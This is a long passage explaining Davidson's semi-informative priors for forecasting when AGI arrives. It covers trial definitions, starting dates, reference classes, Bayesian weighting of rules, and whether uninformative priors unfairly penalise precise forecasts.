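For the input that makes the most difference, Davidson favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He draws this range from several reference classes but calls the arguments for it fairly weak.

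In this model, researchers' long failure to build AGI, which people often cite as evidence that it must be far off, can lower a high forecast but has little effect on a low one. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the chance of arrival within 16 years is 1.6% before any failures and 1.5% after 64 failures. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 is therefore relying almost entirely on a belief that it looked extremely hard in 1956.

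The number of virtual successes matters less. Davidson chooses it by asking what a reasonable person would conclude from a long run of failures after starting with a chance of 1/100 a year. With 0.1 virtual successes, 50 years of failure lower the estimate to 1/600, which he considers far too large a drop because 50 years of failure are not very surprising at that starting chance. With ten, a century of failure lowers the estimate only to 1/110, which he considers too small a drop because a century of failure is somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 37%. With one, a century of failure lowers the estimate to 1/200. He settles on a range from 0.5 to 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The choice has more effect over longer periods. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, the same move lowers the chance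 of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year counts as one trial whether ten or ten thousand people are working on the problem. To account for the size of the effort, Davidson also defines trials as percentage increases in the total researcher-years so far.

If we instead counted every researcher-year as a trial, exponential growth in a field would put most of the probability in a short period after a certain number of years. That is a strangely confident forecast to make from very little knowledge. The chance of success would also stay high for ever, even after a thousand years of growing effort with no result.

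Davidson supports the percentage version with a standard economic model of research, in which the level of technology A improves at a rate proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by A^φ, where φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If φ is below one, as he argues from twentieth-century data, A is proportional to a fixed power of the total researcher-years. With φ at one half, for example, A grows as the square of the total, so 1% more researcher-years always improves the technology by about 2%. If we also assume that each 1% improvement in the technology is equally likely to produce AGI, then each 1% increase in researcher-years is also equally likely to produce it. This conclusion depends heavily on that last assumption, which Davidson accepts is not trivial.

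He takes 4.3% a year as the typical growth of research and counts one year of such growth as one trial, with the same first-trial probability of 1/300. His preferred source suggests that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, or roughly 2.5 trials a year. That makes 160 failed trials by the end of 2020 and another 40 trials by 2036. The chance of arrival is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, nearly double the calendar-year figure.

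Faster growth raises the forecast, even though it adds failures to the past as well as opportunities to the future. With k trials a year, the chance by 2036 is 16k/(299 + 80k). The 299, which reflects the initial scepticism, stays fixed as k increases, so the chance climbs from 4.2% at one trial a year towards Laplace's answer of 20%. The result also depends on what counts as typical growth. If Davidson doubles his figure for typical growth to 8.6%, the 8% forecast drops to 5.1%.

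#### Compute

The third kind of trial is a percentage increase in compute, which here means the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. To compare compute with researcher-years, Davidson uses an analysis by the AI company OpenAI, which found that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings, over seven years. Total researcher-years had roughly doubled in the same period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as worth about five doublings of compute. Davidson's shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, simplifies this to one trial for every 20% increase in compute.

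A tenfold increase is then about 13 trials. Davidson starts counting from the computation that one dollar bought in 1956. By 2020, when OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 for around $4.6 million, computation had grown tenfold almost 18 times, which makes about 220 failed trials. He expected computation to become another hundred times cheaper by 2036. Spending $100 million on the largest system would then add about 40 trials, and spending $100 billion would add about 80. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chances of AGI by 2036 are 7% and 13% respectively.

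He also tried choosing the first-trial probability from biology, an approach he calls highly speculative. One version gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a system uses as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years, or about 10^24 basic operations. Another gives it no chance below 10^21 operations and a 50% chance by 10^41, an estimate of the computation done by the nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history.

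The version based on evolution assumes that AGI needs far more computation than the version based on a single brain does, yet it gives a higher forecast for 2036 (13% to 22%, compared with 9% to 16%). It counts failures only from 10^21 operations, and GPT-3 used only about 300 times that, so few failures have lowered its forecast. The version based on a single brain counts failures from 1956, and by 2020 computation had almost reached the level at which it gave even odds of AGI, without success. Davidson averages these two forecasts with the 7% to 13% above and one from a log-uniform prior over compute, and arrives at 15%.

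This table gives his results for the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The outer columns combine an extreme first-trial probability with extreme forecasts of how fast research and compute will grow.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

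### Combining the rules

Davidson gives each of these rules an initial weight instead of choosing one. He then updates the weights using Bayes' theorem, based on the probability of no AGI by 2020 under each rule.

Suppose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight. The chances of 64 years of failure under them are 12%, 61% and 94%, respectively. After updating on those 64 years, their weights are 7%, 36% and 56%, and the combined chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%. With equal weights, it would be 9.5%.

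Davidson at first thought this step was optional, but leaving it out produces contradictions. In his example, a button is equally likely to never make a sound or to make one on half of all presses. Someone who never updates these odds gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which implies a 58% chance of at least one sound in the first three presses. But they also give a 50% chance to the button never making a sound, so the chance of hearing one in those three presses can't be more than 50%.

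Davidson treats "AGI is impossible" as one more rule, under which the probability of no AGI by 2020 was 100%. If this rule starts with a weight of 20% and the calendar-year rule with f at 1/300 gets the rest, its weight rises only to 23%, and including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The increase is much smaller than under Haldane's rule, where 70 failures raised an even chance of impossibility to 98.6%. With Davidson's prior in place of Laplace's, the same even chance would rise to 55%.

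His final estimates combine all of this. He set the weights by intuition.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
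| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts most of its weight on late starting dates. Davidson gets the two ends of the 1% to 18% range by making several cautious or several bold choices at once, so the range is not a confidence interval. He considers both ends quite extreme.

One of the academic reviewers objected to reducing everything to a single probability, because it hides how little confidence anyone should have in it. The reviewer would have kept the separate distributions, each with its own weight, and applied a decision rule that uses them all.

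The difference can change what someone decides to do. Suppose there are five equally weighted distributions, and AGI is far away under four of them and near under the fifth. Preparing for AGI is worth 3 if it is near and 0 if it is far, and not preparing is worth 1 either way. Preparing is worth 0.6 on average, so someone who maximises the average would not prepare. But the most anyone could regret preparing is 1, and the most anyone could regret not preparing is 2, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret would prepare. Only the person maximising the average could decide using a single probability.

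### Inventions are not coin tosses

This framework, like Laplace's rule, can be criticized for assuming that research consists of independent trials with a constant chance of success. A ban or a war, for example, could suddenly change that chance. It is also hard to say what the "first trial" was. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, but with calendar years as trials the formula makes 1957 the most likely year for it. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic, and discussed it at length in a reply to a review by Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser.

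Part of his answer is to try more realistic models. In one, AGI requires several independent achievements, each with its own first-trial probability, which makes success very unlikely in the early years. He adjusts the inputs to keep the chance of AGI within the first 100 years at 25%. The chance by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because probability has moved from the early years to later ones. When the achievements have to come one after another, after about 50 years the chance of success in the next year is within a factor of two of the simple model's.

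These models give results similar to the simple one's largely because they include no information about how many achievements are still missing, so there might have been only one left in 2020. Adding that information can change the results greatly. If a forecaster knew that three independent achievements had all been missing since 1956, and used Laplace's rule for each, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be 20% cubed, or 0.8%. Davidson deliberately leaves out such knowledge, but many people who reject his numbers are probably relying on it.

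He gives a more general reply in Appendix 12 of the report, where he argues that nobody has to believe in the trials, because they only generate a probability distribution over the arrival date. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of f, the chance that AGI first arrives on trial n is β/((β + n − 1)(β + n)), where β is 1/f − 1. We can judge this distribution directly, without reference to the trials. The first-trial probability is then no longer a claim about 1957. A value of 1/300 just means that the median wait is 299 years and that AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first century.

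This seems a good answer to the complaint about the first trial. It only partly answers the other complaint because, as Davidson points out, without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this curve. He argues instead that the choice of curve makes little difference. If we keep the first-trial probability at 1/300 but spread the probability evenly over the years instead of letting it decline, the chance by 2036 is 5.3% instead of 4.2%. But with a first-trial probability of 1/100, it is 16% instead of 8.9%. He expects any reasonable curve with the same inputs to give an answer within a factor of two, though he says the argument is not conclusive.

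People can disagree about what counts as "reasonable". Someone in 1956 could also give AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 100 years, but think it impossible for the first 64 years and equally likely to arrive in each of the remaining 36. At the end of 2020, this person would give AGI an 11% chance of arriving by 2036, more than two and a half times Davidson's figure. Davidson would reject this distribution because someone who knows so little has no grounds for singling out a particular period, but someone who thinks AGI had to wait for fast computers would disagree.

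The framework also fails when a forecaster is confident of an upper limit. Suppose a forecaster is sure that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40. Because the framework's distributions have long tails, leaving only 10% of the probability beyond 10^40 requires concentrating the rest near the start, which puts more than 50% below 10^23. Davidson recommends a log-uniform prior in such cases.

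### Using the estimates now

The 8% is a forecast from the end of 2020, and part of the period it covered has passed. Davidson calculated in advance that if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. The estimate from the calendar-year rule alone falls only from 4.2% to 2.9%, so the other rules and the change in their weights must account for the rest of the drop.

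Even the 4.6% relies on forecasts of research and compute that Davidson made in 2020. If compute grows faster than expected, the trials happen sooner. The simplest example is the version based on evolution, which reaches even odds after 20 tenfold increases in compute from its starting point. In 2020, GPT-3 was about 2.5 tenfold increases above that start. Davidson's lower forecast for 2036 added another 3.3, which gives a probability of 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%.

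Suppose that someone trains a system with a thousand times the compute of GPT-3 and it is not AGI. That uses up three of those 3.3 tenfold increases. If the compute forecast for 2036 stays the same, the chance of AGI by then falls to about 1%. With Davidson's higher forecast of 6.3 tenfold increases, it falls from 22% to 12%. Most of the drop comes from having less growth left, since the failures lower the chance for the next tenfold increase only from 4.3% to 3.8%. Rapid growth in compute raises the forecast only until it has happened, after which it counts as a series of failures. Anyone who wants to reuse the compute estimates for a later date therefore needs a new forecast of compute.

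The larger omission is everything people have learned from AI systems themselves. In 2021, Davidson thought this evidence should lower the near-term figures, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. A forecaster who thinks today's systems are close should raise those figures, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to reach a given probability. A prior of 2.6% for arrival by 2036 is odds of about 1 to 37. To reach even odds, the forecaster has to believe that the current evidence from AI is about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is if AGI won't. Starting from 4.6%, the required factor is about 21.

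## How the starting date and the reference class change the answer

To use the formulas in the last two sections, a forecaster must choose a date from which to count failures and a reference class of past projects that most resemble the technology. The starting date matters a great deal to someone with an uninformative prior, but very little to someone who expected a long wait all along. The reference class matters mainly to the second forecaster, because that expectation comes from it.

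### Moving the starting date

The table gives the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026. The third column uses t/(T + t), and the last two use the semi-informative formula with each calendar year as a trial.

| Start | Reason for choosing it | t/(T + t) | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | Philosophers try to represent reasoning in symbols | 2.6% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
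| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1956 | AI becomes a research field | 12.5% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | Computing power like the brain's becomes affordable | 28% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | Spending on the largest AI systems starts to climb steeply | 42% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

Moving the starting date from 1956 to 2012 more than triples the figure in the third column but adds only half a percentage point to the figure in the last column.

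Davidson explains the difference with a traveller who has spent ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If the traveller initially gave rain an even chance, the chance for the next day drops to 1/12. If the starting chance was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because the traveller already expected ten dry days. In the same way, someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given 70 years without AGI an 81% chance.

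With one virtual success, each year of failure adds one year to the median further wait, whatever the first-trial probability. If that probability is 1/300, the median was 299 years in 1956 and is 369 years after 70 failures. Counting from 2000 discards 44 of those failures, which shortens the median by 12%, to 325 years. Under t/(T + t), the median is 70 years, and discarding the same 44 failures shortens it to 26. At 1/300, ignoring every failure so far gives a 3.2% probability for the next ten years, the highest that any choice of starting date can produce.

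Davidson's own tests, which estimate the probability of arrival between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036, show the same pattern. Moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the probability under Laplace's rule from 7% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a larger move, from 1650 to 2000, raises it only from 2.3% to 4.8%, and with 1/1,000, from 1.2% to 1.5%.

Davidson also considers starting the count in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate parts of their work and AGI would automate all of it. Counting every year equally gives about 0.2% by 2036 whatever the first-trial probability, but it treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. He therefore gives the earlier years less weight, in proportion to world population, to world economic growth, or to growth in French output per person (France has long records and was near the technological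 frontier in both Roman and modern times). If the average year since 1956 counts as one trial, the seven thousand years before it add up to 168, 220 or 139 trials, depending on the measure. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance by 2036 then falls from 4.2% to about 3%. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 20% to between 5% and 7%.

The starting date matters more when trials are units of research effort, because a fast-growing field produces more failed trials per year and the starting date determines which of them count. With researcher-years as trials, starting in 2000 raises Davidson's central estimate from 8% to 10% and his high estimate from 15% to 25%.

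### What could justify a start

Davidson thinks the right starting date is one before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of later success. This depends on whether the earlier work could have succeeded, and the year the field was named is only a rough guide to that.

The argument for starting in 1956 is that the field aimed at roughly AGI from the beginning. The organisers of that year's workshop at Dartmouth College proposed to work from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The argument against is that the computers may have been far too weak. If AGI needs about as much computing power as a human brain, nobody could have built it in the 1960s, and failures from that decade are almost no evidence about the 2030s. Davidson's alternative start is 2000, roughly the first year in which $1 billion would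 buy machines capable of 10^15 operations per second, a colleague's median estimate of what it takes to match the brain. Both the estimate and the budget are debatable, and a smaller budget would give a later date.

Growth in funding could justify an even later starting date. Davidson notes that spending on computation for the largest AI systems grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. But a forecaster who thinks the earlier effort was too small can keep the earlier date and count effort instead of years. This gives the early failures a low weight, which seems better than giving them none.

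A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the framework, shares the complaint that there was no clear "first trial". This is a serious problem for the formula t/(T + t), because its answer depends heavily on the starting date. But with a first-trial probability of 1/300, choosing 1945, 1956 or 2000 changes the answer by less than half a percentage point.

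### Choosing the start after the fact

A start in 2012 looks natural today because of what AI systems have done since, which a forecaster in 2011 couldn't have known. If a forecaster finds a good reason to restart the count every 14 years, t/(T + t) never gives less than a 42% chance of arrival in the next ten years, however long the technology takes. At that rate, the seven decades since 1956 would have had at most a 2.3% chance of passing without an arrival. The habit of restarting would therefore have produced terrible forecasts, even though each restart might have looked reasonable at the time.

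Averaging over several starting dates doesn't fix this. A forecaster might give equal weight to 1956, 2000 and 2012, treat AGI as impossible before each start, and use Laplace's rule with yearly trials after it. The chances of no AGI by the end of 2026 are 1/71, 1/27 and 1/15 for the three dates. Updating on the absence of AGI changes their weights to 12%, 31% and 57%. The latest date gains the most because it implies the fewest trials in which AGI could have arrived. This update is legitimate only if the forecaster would have given 2012 a third of the weight in 1956, when 2030 and 2050 were also possible starts.

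Restarting the count can also lead a forecaster to use the same evidence twice. Someone who restarts it in 2012 because AI began to improve quickly has already used that improvement to raise the forecast. If they raise it again because AI has improved quickly, they reuse at least some of that evidence.

Sevilla and Erdil give an exact correction for a related mistake, which arises when a forecaster starts the observation period at an event's first occurrence. After S occurrences in T years, their rule normally gives (T/(T + t))^(S+1) as the chance of none in the next t years. If the period starts at the first occurrence, the exponent drops to S, because that occurrence was certain to be included and so is no evidence about the rate.

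By their count, three pandemics have killed more than 3% of the world's population, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If the record covers about 1,860 years, the chance of another within a century is 15% with the correction and 19% without it. The correction is larger when there are fewer cases. For someone who knows only that Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was seven years ago, the chance of another within seven and a half years is 52% with the correction and 77% without it.

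The correction applies to lists of earlier inventions that start with the first one anybody remembers. It doesn't apply directly to AGI, which hasn't occurred yet.

### The reference class problem

A life insurer could class a 50-year-old marathon runner who smokes with other 50-year-olds, other runners or other smokers, and each class has a different death rate. This is the reference class problem. The standard philosophical treatment, Alan Hájek's *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that all the main accounts of probability have some form of the problem, including versions of the one that treats probability as degree of belief. Philosophers had usually treated it as a difficulty for accounts that define probability as frequency.

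Part of Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. AGI by 2036 has one probability given that AGI is the goal of a scientific field, and another given that it would transform society. The two can differ without contradiction, so nobody needs to ask which is the real one. But Hájek concedes that this leaves open which probability should guide what we believe and do, which a forecaster needs to know.

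Narrowing the reference class makes its members more alike but leaves fewer of them. A class that matched AGI in every respect would have no past members, so Davidson uses four broader classes. The table converts his first-trial probabilities into chances of arrival by the end of 2036, calculated as of the end of 2026 with trials counted from 1956.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
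|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible goal of a serious scientific field | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Ambitious technology that scientists are trying to build now | Below 1/100, or 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 5.6%, or 2.6% | Weakly informative |
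| Notable mathematical conjecture | About 1/170 | 4.0% | Least informative |

#### Goals of scientific fields

Davidson lists 11 cases for this class, with a median completion time of 75 years. In his shorter account, he gives examples of how far a field can get within decades. In 1930 physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force, but there was an atomic bomb by 1945 and a nuclear power plant by 1951. Treatments for infection were primitive in 1900, but by 1962 most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market. Before 1900 nobody had managed sustained, controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, but people landed on the Moon in 1969.

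He concludes that we should give a serious field at least a 5% chance of reaching a goal like AGI within 50 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of at least about 1/1,000. He would not go above 50%, which corresponds to about 1/50.

#### Transformative technologies

Some people doubt that AGI is near because its effects would be so large. Davidson quantifies this doubt by asking how often such large changes happen. He suggests counting the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two such changes in 10,000 years give a chance of one in 5,000 per year. If the record starts with the Neolithic Revolution, Sevilla and Erdil's correction lowers the chance of another such change in the next decade from 0.3% to 0.2%.

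But technology now improves much faster than it did for most of those 10,000 years. Davidson assumes that a year with twice as much technological progress is twice as likely to bring a transformative development. The chance of such a development in 1957 is then between 1/130 and 1/40, at least 38 times the simple average. The chance for AGI can't be higher than this, since AGI is only one of the developments that would count.

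The result is proportional to the number of past cases. Someone who also counted writing, printing, electricity and the computer would have six cases instead of two, and a range from 1/43 to 1/13. Someone who thinks that nothing so far compares with AGI would have no cases. Davidson gives the class limited weight because the result depends so much on which cases are counted.

#### Technologies under development, and conjectures

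We can use the class of current projects to check the other reference classes. If scientists are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a 5% chance of arriving in the next decade, we should expect an average of half an arrival per decade. Davidson thinks the true figure is lower, which caps the first-trial probability at about 1/100. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, which introduces Davidson's report, points out that the prior should also work for other technologies in the same classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and ending death from ageing. The more technologies we include, the lower the cap has to be. With 20 technologies, an average of half an arrival per decade allows only a 2.5% chance for each.

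The research group AI Impacts found that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Of the four reference classes, this one has the best data but is the least like AGI, unless AGI now depends on a single deep insight.

### The projects that nobody lists

Davidson acknowledges that his list of scientific successes has a selection bias, and tries to allow for it in his cautious estimate of 1/300. The size of the bias depends on how many failures are missing from the list. A median of 75 years, taken at face value, gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 6.5% chance of AGI by 2036.

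Now suppose that for each of the 11 successes there was one comparable but forgotten project that had still not succeeded after 75 years. Only a quarter of all the projects would then have succeeded within 75 years, so the first-trial probability would be 1/226 and the chance by 2036 would be 3.3%. With three forgotten projects for each success, those figures would be 1/526 and 1.7%. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it would be hard to find out, because abandoned projects leave few records and people often redescribe a failed goal as a more modest one.

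A list of failures can also be biased. Reviewers suggested to Davidson an alternative class of "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the Moon flight. But ambitions that people achieved long ago, such as talking to someone on another continent, no longer look crazy, so they are less likely to make the list.

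### When each side has its own class

Forecasters sometimes call a dispute over reference classes "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering one class with another. An optimist about AGI points to nuclear power and flight, and a sceptic points to immortality and teleportation. Suppose the sceptic counts 2,000 years of trying for each of the six ancient ambitions, with one success in total. That gives a first-trial probability of about 1/10,000 and a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2036. Taking the optimist's list at face value gives 6.5%, 65 times as high. More data about flight or immortality won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which data is relevant.

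A more optimistic reference class doesn't always raise the forecast, though. If 20% of the initial weight is on AGI being impossible, Davidson finds that a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, but 1/10 gives only 5.9%. The more likely early success was, the more strongly the failures so far suggest that AGI is impossible, and with 1/10 they raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 67%.

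#### Averaging

If we compromise between these estimates by averaging them, the result depends on which quantity we average. The first-trial probability is 1/76 for the optimist, 1/170 from mathematics and 1/10,000 for the sceptic. The average of these is 1/157, which gives a 4.2% chance by 2036. Averaging the median waits instead gives a median of about 3,400 years and a 0.3% chance by the same date.

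It makes more sense to treat the classes as rival hypotheses, as Davidson does with his rules. Starting with equal weights and updating them on 70 years of failure gives 2.8%. The updating follows from the probability calculus, but the choice of equal weights does not. If the optimist splits the scientific successes into two classes, physics and medicine, each giving 1/76, the answer rises to 3.5% without any new evidence. The principle of indifference had the same weakness.

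#### Weighting by similarity

Weighting the classes by how closely they resemble AGI prevents the trick of splitting a class in two, because the halves would have to share its original weight. But people judge similarity differently, so they will disagree about the weights. If the optimist gives the three classes weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the sceptic reverses them, their forecasts after updating are 4.8% and 1.1%. These differ by a factor of a little over four, instead of 65. The method helps as long as each side gives the other's class some weight.

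Davidson did not find it useful to combine his reference classes with a precise formula, so he weighted them informally and used judgement to choose his range for the first-trial probability and his preferred value of 1/300. The class definitions also use vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", so a slightly easier or harder version of AGI would probably get the same numbers.

#### Reporting the spread

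A forecaster can also report the answer from each class. In the example, the forecast would be "0.1%, 4.0% or 6.5%, depending on the class", which lets readers see where the disagreement lies. But the spread is not a confidence interval, because it depends on which classes the forecaster thought of.

A forecaster can build some of the spread into the prior itself. Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, two of Davidson's reviewers, linked reference classes to the number of virtual successes. If AGI clearly belongs to one class whose members were all about equally hard, the forecaster can be confident of the difficulty and use more virtual successes. If several classes fit loosely and their members vary a lot in difficulty, the forecaster should use fewer. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated from 2020, is 5.1% with ten virtual successes and 3.6% with half of one.

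These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the first-trial probability. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from the numbers he takes from each class by at least a factor of three in either direction. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three gives a chance between 1.0% and 5.6% by 2036, as of the end of 2026. If the first-trial probability stays at 1/300, moving the starting date from 1956 to 2012 raises the chance only from 2.6% to 3.1%, so a forecaster with this kind of prior should spend time finding forgotten projects rather than arguing about when AI research began.

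## Whether uninformative priors favour vague predictions

Many of the priors so far give only a few per cent to any particular decade. Some people turn this into a general argument against precise forecasts:

1. Someone who doesn't know when a technology will arrive should spread probability evenly over the possible dates.
2. A narrow window then gets less probability than a wide one.
3. The less probable a claim is beforehand, the more evidence it needs.
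4. So a forecaster who names a narrow window has a heavier burden of proof than one who names a wide window, or none.

This argument came up in an online debate about superintelligence (AI far better than people at mental work). One side held that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic, himself an AI researcher, replied that any single decade, out of all the possible ones, starts with a chance far below 1%. On this view, anyone who expects superintelligence soon needs evidence strong enough to overcome that low prior, and the critic thought nobody had provided it.

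Step 3 is just Bayes' rule. The trouble is in the other steps.

### Evenly over what?

A prior spread "evenly over all possible decades" isn't defined until someone chooses the last decade. As with the earlier uniform priors on the date, that cut-off then determines the probability of each decade, and with no cut-off every decade gets zero. To give a decade only 0.1%, the critic would have to spread the probability over 10,000 years or put nearly all of it on "never". Either choice is a strong opinion about how hard superintelligence is, which can't be derived from ignorance.

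Another participant in the debate started with a 25% chance over the next hundred years, or 2.5% per decade, then divided the figure for the coming decade by five to get 0.5%. This is fairly close to the critic's figure, but a reader can see and dispute the two judgements behind it.

The priors from earlier sections rarely go that low. Under t/(T + t), the next decade gets less than 1% only after 990 years of failure. Davidson's formula gives 0.1% only if the first-trial probability is as low as the one from the ancient ambitions, which is a tenth of the lowest value he favours. Superintelligence is a harder target than the AGI he was asking about, so some reduction is fair, but its size should come from an argument about superintelligence rather than from the number of possible decades.

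A window's probability depends on its position as well as its width. After a 70-year wait, t/(T + t) gives 12.5% to the next ten years. If we count from the end of 2026, the ten years from 2100 to 2109 begin in 73 years and get 70/143 − 70/153, or 3.2%. A window that opens in 2100 has to run through 2148, a span of 49 years, to be as probable as the next ten years.

One part of step 2 holds for every prior. A window can't be more probable than a wider one that contains it, so "in 2031" is never more probable than "in the 2030s". When neither window contains the other, the narrower one may well be more probable.

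### "Not before 2050" is also a window

A sceptic who says "not before 2050" has named a window that opens in 2050 and never closes, though they may seem to have claimed very little because they haven't named a date. The table compares this claim with some others about AGI, as of the end of 2026, counting failures from 1956.

| Claim | t/(T + t) | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives 2027–2036 | 12.5% | 2.6% |
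| Arrives before 2050 | 24.7% | 5.9% |
| Arrives 2050–2059 | 7.3% | 2.3% |
| Arrives 2100–2109 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| Does not arrive before 2050 | 75.3% | 94.1% |

Under t/(T + t), "not before 2050" starts at 75% without any evidence about AI. That is a good prior for the claim, but it is high because the claim covers so many dates, and the sceptic deserves no credit for it. "At some time after 2026, or never" would start at 100%. If the sceptic had to name a decade and chose the 2050s, that forecast would start at 7.3%, lower than the 12.5% for the decade that has just begun.

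The burden of proof also depends on how sure each side wants to be. Suppose the sceptic is 95% sure that AGI won't arrive before 2050. Under t/(T + t), the prior odds are about 3 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the sceptic needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 6. An opponent who gives even odds of arrival before 2050 needs a factor of only 3. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the sceptic needs a factor of about 1.2 and the opponent needs 16. The heavier burden moves from the sceptic to the opponent because the prior changed, not their claims, and they would have to argue about the prior anyway.

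### The window and the person who names it

Astronomers predict eclipses to the minute. A randomly chosen minute has a tiny prior probability of containing an eclipse, but people accept these predictions without demanding extraordinary evidence. Astronomers' track record gives a high prior probability that their predictions are right.

A small model shows how the two fit together. Suppose everyone agrees that a technology will arrive within a certain 51 years, and that each of the 17 three-year windows in that period is equally likely. Any one window has a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%. Now a forecaster names one. If forecasters of this kind pick the right window 30% of the time, and spread their mistakes evenly over the other 16, the calculation goes as follows:

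- If the arrival will fall in the named window, the chance that the forecaster would have named it is 30%.
- If it will fall elsewhere, the chance is 70%/16, or 4.4%.
- The Bayes factor is 30/4.4, or about 6.9.
- The prior odds of 1 to 16 become 0.43 to 1, which is a probability of 30%.

So the probability of the named window equals the forecaster's hit rate. A listener who then lowers the 30% because three-year windows are improbable counts the same difficulty twice, since the hit rate already reflects how hard it is to choose among 17 windows. A forecaster who guesses at random is right 1/17 of the time, so the Bayes factor is one and the window's probability stays at 5.9%.

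A forecasting model works in much the same way, except that someone who gives the model a 30% chance, and agrees that it makes arrival in a particular three-year window inevitable, must give that window at least 30%. They can't also keep 5.9% for the window. The 5.9% came from a calculation that left the model out, so there is no special reason to keep it and revise the 30% instead.

### What a hit is worth

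Suppose a precise model spreads its probability evenly over 3 years, and a broad model spreads it evenly over 50 years that include those 3. If the technology arrives in one of the 3 years, the precise model gave that year a probability of 1/3 and the broad model gave it 1/50, so the Bayes factor in favour of the precise model is 50/3, or about 16.7. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the precise model now has a probability of about 94%.

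Suppose instead that someone had set the precise model's prior odds at 3 to 50, in proportion to the widths of the two windows. After the arrival, the odds are 3/50 × 50/3 = 1. The update cancels the initial penalty, so the precise model is only as probable as the one that spread its probability over 50 years.

If the technology arrives in one of the other 47 years, the precise model is ruled out, because it gave that year no probability. Few forecasters are that certain, so the table also includes a model that puts 90% on the 3 years and spreads 10% over the remaining 47. The table shows the probability of the precise model after the arrival, assuming that either it or the broad model is true.

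| Precise model | Arrival | Models start level | Precise model starts at 3 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 3 years | In the 3 years | 94% | 50% |
| All on 3 years | In the other 47 | 0% | 0% |
| 90% on 3 years | In the 3 years | 94% | 47% |
| 90% on 3 years | In the other 47 | 9.6% | 0.6% |

If a model reserves 10% of its probability for dates outside its predicted range, it loses very little support when the date falls inside the range, and it isn't ruled out when the date falls outside. A date outside the range still cuts the model's odds by a factor of about 9.

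These rewards don't favour precision unfairly, because a false precise model would rarely receive them. If the broad model is true, there is a 6% chance that the arrival falls in the narrow window, which multiplies the precise model's odds by 16.7, and a 94% chance that it falls outside, which reduces them to zero. On average, the odds are multiplied by 0.06 × 16.7, or about 1, so precision gives a false model no expected gain.

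This is why discounting a forecast for precision alone penalises it twice. The risk of a miss is already the full penalty for a narrow window. If we also multiply the precise model's prior by 3/50, a miss still discredits the model, while a hit only returns it to where it would have started without the discount.

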